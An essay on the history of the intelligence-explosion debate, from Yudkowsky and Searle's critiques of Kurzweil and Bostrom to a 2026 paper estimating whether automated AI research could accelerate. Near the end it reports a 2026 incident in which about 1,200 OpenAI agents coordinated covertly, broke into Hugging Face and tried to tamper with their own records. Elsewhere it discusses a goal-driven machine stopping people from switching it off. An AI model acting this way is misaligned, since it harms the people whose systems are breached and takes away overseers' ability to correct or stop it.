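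Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded much of this objection in 2010. They wrote that reducing the risks would become easier as advanced AI got closer, and recommended focusing on work whose benefits would compound. Their suggestions included theories of how a program can change itself and keep its goals, models of how the risk might develop, better forecasting, and international cooperation to avoid an arms race. They admitted that their institute was too small to do all this and hoped to get others started.

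If the benefit of early work doubles every ten years because researchers train other researchers, work done thirty years before it is needed is worth eight times as much as the same work done at the last minute. Waiting is then better only if knowing the machine's design would make the work more than eight times as effective. Waiting is also risky when nobody knows when the machine will arrive, because nobody can then plan to start ten years before it does.

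The objection seems strong against detailed safety designs for machines that nobody could yet describe, but weak against creating a field of people who could recognize the right problem when it appeared. Muehlhauser asked for both. Drawing attention to the problem was also risky, because the smart young people he wanted to persuade might have decided that building such a powerful machine sounded more exciting than making it safe.

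### Other uses of the money

A risk can be enormous without being the best thing to work on. Suppose that a billion dollars spent on AI safety removes one hundredth of a 10 percent risk of extinction. Counting only people alive now, that saves 8 million lives in expectation, at $125 each. If the money removes only one part in 100,000 of the risk, it saves 8,000 lives, at $125,000 each. A charity that could save a life for $5,000 would be a worse choice in the first case and a much better one in the second. The charity and AI safety would save equally many lives per dollar if the billion dollars removed one part in 4,000 of the risk.

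The comparison therefore depends on how much difference extra work makes, which is the fourth premise. Muehlhauser says only that donating and persuading people "probably reduce AI risk". That may be reason enough to do both, but it doesn't show that they are the most important thing people can do.

Someone who accepts that AI is the most important subject still has to choose how to work on it. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding criticizes moving quickly from "AI will dominate the future" to the view that the best response is technical research on fast takeoffs. He thinks many other practical conclusions are compatible with the same premise, though he does not call that view unreasonable. If Hanson was right about takeoff, for example, laws and economic institutions may matter more than the design of the first machine.

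### The likeness to religion

Muehlhauser raises the most personal objection himself in *My Own Story*. He imagines a critic who says that Muehlhauser grew up believing he had a mission to save humanity before a superpowerful being arrived, lost his faith, and found the same thing in the intelligence explosion.

He considers three replies. The first is that this is "psychologizing" and irrelevant to whether his claims are true. He agrees, but adds that his psychology is still some evidence about how people should respond to what he writes. The second is that it isn't quite what happened. He does not remember feeling that Christ's return was near, though his church committed him to the idea, and he admits to being drawn to "epic" things such as the film *Avatar*. The third is that other people vouch for him. Readers of his atheism blog had seen him change his mind and took the subject more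 seriously because he did, and the Singularity Institute made him its director partly because he was willing to say "oops". He then asks readers to treat what he says with plenty of skepticism.

The first reply, with its concession, is the best. To illustrate why with made-up numbers, suppose a careful person would accept a true argument of this kind 90 percent of the time and a false one 10 percent of the time. That person's acceptance multiplies the odds that the argument is true by nine. If somebody who longs for an epic purpose would accept true arguments just as often, but false ones 60 percent of the time, his acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.5. His conversion is weaker evidence for the argument, but it is not evidence against it. The third reply adds little, because the readers who followed him and the institute that hired him are the people most likely to have been convinced.

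Like many prophets, Muehlhauser tells his readers that they live at the decisive moment in history, that most people cannot see it, and that the right choice leads to a world without pain or death. Outsiders noticed something similar in the wider movement. The New Atlantis compared the people around MIRI to Mr. Spock and reported that they were becoming Silicon Valley's "gurus of rational uplift". MIRI's associated centre sold rationality workshops for $3,900.

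The argument still differs from a religious faith in important ways. Muehlhauser does not promise that anyone will be saved, since he thinks nothing in physics prevents humanity from failing and dying. He gives reasons that people can examine one at a time, and critics such as Hanson and Thorstad rejected particular steps without having to reject everything. The resemblance to religion is a good reason to distrust the authors' confidence and check their arguments more carefully than usual, but it can't replace checking them, because a real danger might attract the same kind of people.

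### Beyond the machine's goals

Muehlhauser describes two main outcomes. Either people fail to control the explosion and lose everything, or they succeed and the machine solves their other problems. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) rejects this "all or nothing" view. It argues that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress in a decade or less, and that people would face many dangerous decisions in that time even if the AI did what its operators wanted.

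Forethought illustrates this by imagining the last hundred years of events happening in ten. In this scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If technology sped up but people did not, it would be as if they were awake for an hour and forty minutes a day while everything else continued at full speed.

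Whoever controls a superintelligence could use it to take over, which would be a disaster even if someone had controlled the explosion successfully. Other dangers are new weapons, such as engineered diseases and swarms of drones, and a rush to claim resources in space. People would also have to decide what rights digital minds should have, if any deserve them.

According to Forethought, making AI safe first and then asking it for advice would work for only some of the problems. Others will come before there is a superintelligence that people can trust, and some solutions are possible only before it exists. For example, countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will be ahead, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

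The objection about unknown designs applies less to this version of the argument, because Forethought's recommendations do not require anyone to know how a superintelligence will work. Forethought recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries, making the people who run AI companies accountable, and starting on laws for space and digital minds. However, its aims can conflict. Forethought also wants many parties to keep access to the most advanced AI, so that no one group becomes too powerful, but wider access would make it easier for one of them to build the new weapons.

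## How philosophers, scientists and the public received the books

By 2011, when Muehlhauser had to ask for attention, Kurzweil had been getting it for more than ten years. His best-known early critic was the philosopher John Searle, who reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for the New York Review of Books in April 1999.

### Searle and Hofstadter on the books of 1999

For the sake of argument, Searle accepted everything Kurzweil said about the growth of computing power and what computers would be able to do. He argued that none of it would show that a computer had a mind.

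Searle's main example was the chess computer Deep Blue. It examined 200 million positions a second, scored those it could reach on about 8,000 factors, and chose the move that led to the highest score. Searle imagines a man locked in a room who does the same job by hand without knowing how to play chess. People pass him symbols that mean nothing to him, and he looks them up in a rule book and passes other symbols back. With a good enough rule book he will win, but he won't understand chess. Searle concludes that running the program doesn't make a computer understand chess either. He had made the same argument about understanding Chinese in 1980.

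Searle accused Kurzweil of confusing the simulation of a thing with the thing itself. He argued that we should no more expect a simulated brain to be conscious than expect a perfect computer simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza. He also thought Kurzweil mixed up two meanings of "intelligence". In the first sense, a person is more intelligent than a dog because of what goes on in the person's mind, and a pocket calculator has no intelligence at all. In the second, the calculator can be called more intelligent than a person at arithmetic, meaning only that it gets better results.

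Kurzweil had anticipated some of Searle's criticism. Doctors already use devices such as cochlear implants to do the work of nerve tissue, so he asked what would stop them from replacing a whole brain bit by bit while preserving the mind. Searle replied that an implant does the physical work of the tissue it replaces, so Kurzweil was abandoning his own claim that only the software matters. Searle thought people might one day build a conscious machine, as they had built an artificial heart, but only after learning how the brain produces consciousness.

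Searle's objection is a serious problem for the book's prediction that people will have their brains scanned and live on as software. If the software were not conscious, anyone who did this would die. The objection is a much less serious problem for the idea of superintelligence. Searle allowed that machines can be more intelligent than people in the sense of getting better results, and Good's argument requires only a machine that gets better results than people at designing machines.

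Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had heard Kurzweil and Searle argue about conscious robots in a hotel bar in 1998. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, became one of the most widely read responses to Kurzweil. Joy largely believed Kurzweil's forecasts, was frightened by them, and concluded that people should give up research on the most dangerous technologies.

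On April 1, 2000, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, held a symposium at Stanford called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy were on the panel. The announcement, *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, called Kurzweil's and Moravec's 1999 books "serious". In *Controversial Spiritual Robots Debate Now Online*, the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, called the event the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years.

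Hofstadter disliked the books but thought they deserved an answer. In a 2007 interview with *American Scientist*, he compared them to good food blended with dog excrement, so that nobody could tell the good parts from the bad. *Hofstadter on AI*, on the blog Rough Type, quotes him as saying he was very glad AI still had a long way to go. Kurzweil's apparent optimism struck him as "a deeply pessimistic view of the nature of the human mind". He hoped the mind was too subtle for computers to match soon, but this hope was not an argument that they wouldn't.

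The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubted Kurzweil's forecast for a different reason. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he describes history as a few fragile victories against "malice, stupidity, and greed", and thinks people might destroy their civilization before Kurzweil's curves reach a singularity. If the singularity does arrive, he expects frequent outages and terrible customer service.

### The academic replies of 2012

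Chalmers's reconstruction of Good's argument drew many more philosophers into the debate. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published it in 2010 and followed it in 2012 with a symposium of 26 contributions, including ones by Daniel Dennett, Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil.

McDermott's reply about methods that people can extend only so far came from this symposium. Marcus Hutter asked what it would mean for intelligence to explode. He imagined everyone living in a simulated world whose computers become a thousand times faster. The people inside would notice only that the outside world had slowed down, and their thoughts would be no cleverer. Hutter concluded that an explosion in speed need not be an explosion in intelligence.

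Bostrom and Shulman examined Chalmers's argument that people should be able to produce intelligence because evolution did, and were sympathetic to its conclusion. People could have evolved only on a planet where intelligence evolved, so their existence is little evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Bostrom and Shulman looked for evidence less affected by this problem, such as the separate evolution of clever behaviour in crows and octopuses.

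*Singularity Hypotheses*, the Springer volume of the same year, gave one part to sceptics and printed short replies after many of the chapters. The physicist Theodore Modis argued that growth in nature follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Kurzweil accepted this for each technology but relied on a new one to take over. Modis was particularly annoyed that Kurzweil had used Modis's list of historical milestones as evidence. Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti saw no good philosophical objection to human-level AI, but they thought that progress in AI and neuroscience had recently slowed.

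Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello compared belief in the singularity with belief in miracles. They argued that its believers were relying on faith, because they had neither a proof nor the kind of evidence that supports an ordinary prediction. They did not claim that the singularity would never happen. Their argument works against Good's certainty, but less well against Muehlhauser and Salamon's more cautious chapter in the same volume.

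The volume also reprinted a report by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell, who had chaired a panel of AI researchers that met in 2008 and 2009 for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about a large-scale loss of control over machines. It regretted that some people dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked more ordinary opportunities and problems, but it wanted more research on how complex systems behave. In 2012 this was probably the closest AI researchers had to an official view of the subject.

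### Searle on Bostrom

Searle returned to the subject in the New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014, with "What Your Computer Can't Know". He reviewed *Superintelligence* together with a book on information by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. This time he was answering a warning about machines, where Kurzweil had made a promise about them, but he used much the same argument:

1. A computer only manipulates symbols, and the symbols mean something only to the people who use it.
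2. So running a program does not make a computer conscious.
3. Only something conscious can really have beliefs and desires.
4. So a computer cannot want to destroy people.
5. So there is no real danger that superintelligent computers will destroy people on their own.

COVE's short summary, *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, gives Searle's example for the first step. A computer can add two and two and print 4, but the 4 is insignificant without a person to interpret it, so the computer alone is not really computing anything. Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) quotes Searle's conclusion that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle therefore thought people need not fear computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us", as quoted in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle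 and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

Bostrom can accept the first four steps and reject the fifth. His argument needs a machine that predicts the results of its actions and chooses the ones that best serve some goal. He never claimed that a superintelligence would hate anyone. Searle himself had described such a machine in 1999. He said Deep Blue beat Kasparov without having desires or knowing it was playing chess. Another machine could score states of the world by the number of paperclips in them, instead of scoring chess positions. If it predicts well and can act, it will stop people from switching it off whenever doing so leads to a higher score, and it needs no malice to do this.

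Searle anticipated part of this. He agreed that only behaviour matters when a computer flies a plane or plays chess, but insisted that a malicious motive has to be real before anyone should worry about it. He also agreed that a person could program robots to kill every human being they recognised. This seems to defeat the fifth step, because if somebody can build such robots on purpose, somebody might build a machine with the same effects by mistake, which is what Bostrom was worried about.

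The reply still assumes that a machine without understanding could predict and plan well enough to be dangerous outside a game. Searle could not easily deny this after what he had granted Kurzweil, but somebody else could. The reply also takes the machine's goal for granted. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its scoring function, but nobody writes the goals of a trained neural network, and many different goals may fit everything the network has done so far. Searle's view that people read goals into machines has some force here, because calling a network goal-directed is a way of predicting what it will do, and the prediction may fail when circumstances change.

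The value of such machines also depends on whether they would be conscious. If Moravec's "children" replaced people and were not conscious, the result would be Good's "zombie world".

Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed alongside Bostrom's, responded more harshly than Bostrom's defenders, calling the treatment of his book "astonishingly shallow and misguided" in a letter to the New York Review of Books. Readers continued to worry about Searle's objection. In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Searle vs Bostrom crucial considerations for EA AI work*, someone asked whether Bostrom had ever replied, because many people were wasting their time if Searle was right.

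### What Bostrom's book added

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, reviewed *Superintelligence* more fully in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), published in the journal *Futures*. He called it "by far the best work on these issues to date". Earlier writing on long-term risks from AI was mostly conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes such as *Singularity Hypotheses*, and journalistic books such as Barrat's. Brundage found Bostrom's book clearer, more rigorous, more comprehensive and more up to date than these.

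Few of the basic ideas were new, and Brundage credits Yudkowsky with the comparison between the village idiot and Einstein. Bostrom's main addition, according to Brundage, was to work through the ways people might control a superintelligence and show why the obvious ones fail. Bostrom found that most intuitively appealing approaches would be surprisingly dangerous, including building an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong gave the newspapers a cruder example of a failed instruction, saying that an AI told to keep people safe and happy might put everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

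Brundage also thought Bostrom had refuted what Bostrom called the "null hypothesis", that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously yet. Newspaper columnists kept pointing out how limited current AI was, but that didn't answer the concern, because the safety problem might need decades of work.

He was not convinced that there would be an intelligence explosion. He cited Hanson's view that innovation is spread across many projects, and Grace's finding of little evidence for a strong link between spending on a technology and its later progress. Grace's finding is a problem for Bostrom's formula, in which more effort means faster improvement. He also quoted Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher, who suspected that AI research might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity. The same wall might explain why whales and elephants, with their bigger brains, are not superintelligent.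 Computers might then become as smart as people, with quicker access to knowledge, but no smarter.

The chapters on policy disappointed Brundage. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones, but says little about which technologies these are or how anyone would do it.

### Why some books got answers and others did not

A good publisher helped a book get attention but did not guarantee it. Hibbard was a university scientist with an academic publisher, and his book drew far less discussion than Kurzweil's, which came from a trade publisher. Kurzweil was already famous as an inventor, and he wrote about immortality and virtual sex, both of which Searle discussed at some length. Only Yudkowsky's own institute published his *Creating Friendly AI*, and few professional philosophers would have come across it.

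Credentials affected how reviewers wrote as well as whom they reviewed. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 and says it went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a follower of Kurzweil. He introduces a later interview, Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, by saying he is astonished when smart people believe things he finds "preposterous". He also mentions that Yudkowsky never attended college, though he calls him "stubbornly original". Bostrom agreed with Yudkowsky about most of the dangers, but *Machine Smart*, a review of Bostrom in Issues in Science and Technology, says that Bostrom's erudition "bursts from every page" and immediately mentions his background in physics and computational neuroscience.

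Tone also affected how the books were received. Searle complained that Kurzweil presented an unestablished theory as if it were established. Bostrom wrote in his preface that he expected to have made many mistakes, which gave critics less to attack. But a cautious tone and an Oxford professorship don't make an argument sound, and readers who ignored Yudkowsky's version until Bostrom restated it were judging it partly by its author.

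Endorsements from famous readers increased sales more than reviews did. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He then gave $10 million to research on AI safety. Brundage reports that $1.5 million of this went towards a centre led by Bostrom. Wilks lists Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking among those who also applauded the book, and argues that science fiction helped motivate the idea's revival.

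### Changed minds and later books

Most of the prominent scientists who changed their minds did so after using language models. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Later that month he, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

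Hofstadter's change was more painful. In an interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), he said that he had always believed computers could rival human intelligence in principle, but had expected it to take hundreds of years. He now thought they might soon eclipse people, perhaps in five years or in twenty. He found this terrifying and thought about it every day. He had known Kurzweil's and Moravec's arguments for more than twenty years without accepting the dates they predicted, and he attributed his change of mind to the systems themselves, from Deep Blue to GPT-4. He was surprised that a network whose signals run in only one direction could produce anything like deep thought.

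Barrat and Kurzweil took the new systems as confirmation of their views. Barrat's *Our Final Invention* came out again in 2023, ten years after the first edition, with a new preface. Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024 and kept his dates of 2029 and 2045. In 2025 Barrat published *The Intelligence Explosion*, using Good's phrase as the title.

Yudkowsky's views had changed the most. In 2001 he had tried to design a Friendly AI, but in 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence. They argue that companies grow modern AI systems by training rather than designing them, so nobody can choose the systems' goals precisely. The book became a best-seller but had a mixed reception. *New Scientist*'s reviewer found it readable but fatally flawed.

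In June 2026 a large group at Google DeepMind wrote in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) that human-level AI had stopped being "far-fetched speculation" over the previous decade. The group included Hutter, who had written for the Chalmers symposium.

### The paper of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Hinton, Bengio and Horvitz, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to InfoCom's *Researchers Call for State Oversight Before a Possible “Intelligence Explosion”* (2026), a report in Greek, the researchers who work for companies signed in a personal capacity.

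The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up its own progress so much that years of advances take months or less. This claim is narrower than Good's because it covers the pace of progress but not how far the machines would surpass people. The paper concentrates on better software because a company can put an improved AI to work on research almost immediately.

It asserts that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years and possibly all of it. Chan and colleagues estimate how large the automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word), and in one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on up to a day's worth of research work:

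10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

That is 20 million researchers, uncertain by about a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems.

Whether this workforce would keep accelerating depends on two exponents. These are the λ (for extra researchers) and β (for ideas getting harder to find) of Jones's model. The paper's main quantity is

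r = λ / β

and progress accelerates after full automation if r is above 1. (This is not the r in the earlier growth equation, but both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.) Averages from an earlier study of three areas of AI give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine of them take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

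by which time progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth would take about five weeks.

The paper acknowledges that this evidence is weak. The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these intervals extend below 1, so in those areas the data are compatible with progress that fades. The data also come from years when companies were rapidly buying more computers, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from hardware, which would make the estimates of r too high. The value of λ is a reason to suspect this, since Jones's model keeps it at 1 or below. If λ is actually 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, but if r is also lower, there might be no speed-up.

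Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing "mixed". The limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the experiments do have to grow that way. There is no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as three-month training runs, would hold back progress. Chan and colleagues say that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are likely approaching it. A summary of the paper published by the research group GovAI repeats that the feedback loop could overcome such obstacles but leaves out the word "mixed". The paper ends by saying that once an explosion begins, the window for action may close, and Axios used those words in its headline (Olson, 2026).

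One of the paper's examples is also relevant to Searle's argument. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be working on security tests in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own records. Investigators could establish what the agents did without deciding whether they had desires.

The signatures show that opinion has moved a long way. Horvitz had chaired the panel that doubted an explosion in 2009, and Bengio had thought in 2015 that progress might hit a wall. Neither has necessarily abandoned his earlier view completely, because even according to the paper, r must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches physical limits. Hinton explained the change in a post on 3 October, reported by Dong Jing (2026) on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. He wrote that the idea of an explosion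 is old, but that many researchers at the frontier have only recently come to believe it may happen soon.

Opinion remains divided on an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The company researchers know more about the newest systems, but they may have chosen to work there because they already expected such growth. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the policy centre CSET, says some observers think AI's present role in research is the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others think it is more like the change from paper to spreadsheets.

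The 2026 paper cites Good and Turing but none of the books from 1988 to 2014. The books may still have been influential. Yudkowsky wanted people to delay human-level AI, but he may have helped to speed it up. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in building it, had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

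Some people at the AI companies believe in an intelligence explosion partly because they read these authors when they were young, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the authors were right. Hinton's and Hofstadter's views are better evidence because they are based on the machines themselves, but the machines were evidence only that human-level AI might be close. Whether it would then improve itself explosively depends on quantities such as r. Chan and colleagues say that to estimate r properly, researchers need to know how companies divide their spending among staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI that does research. They want governments to consider making the companies report this.
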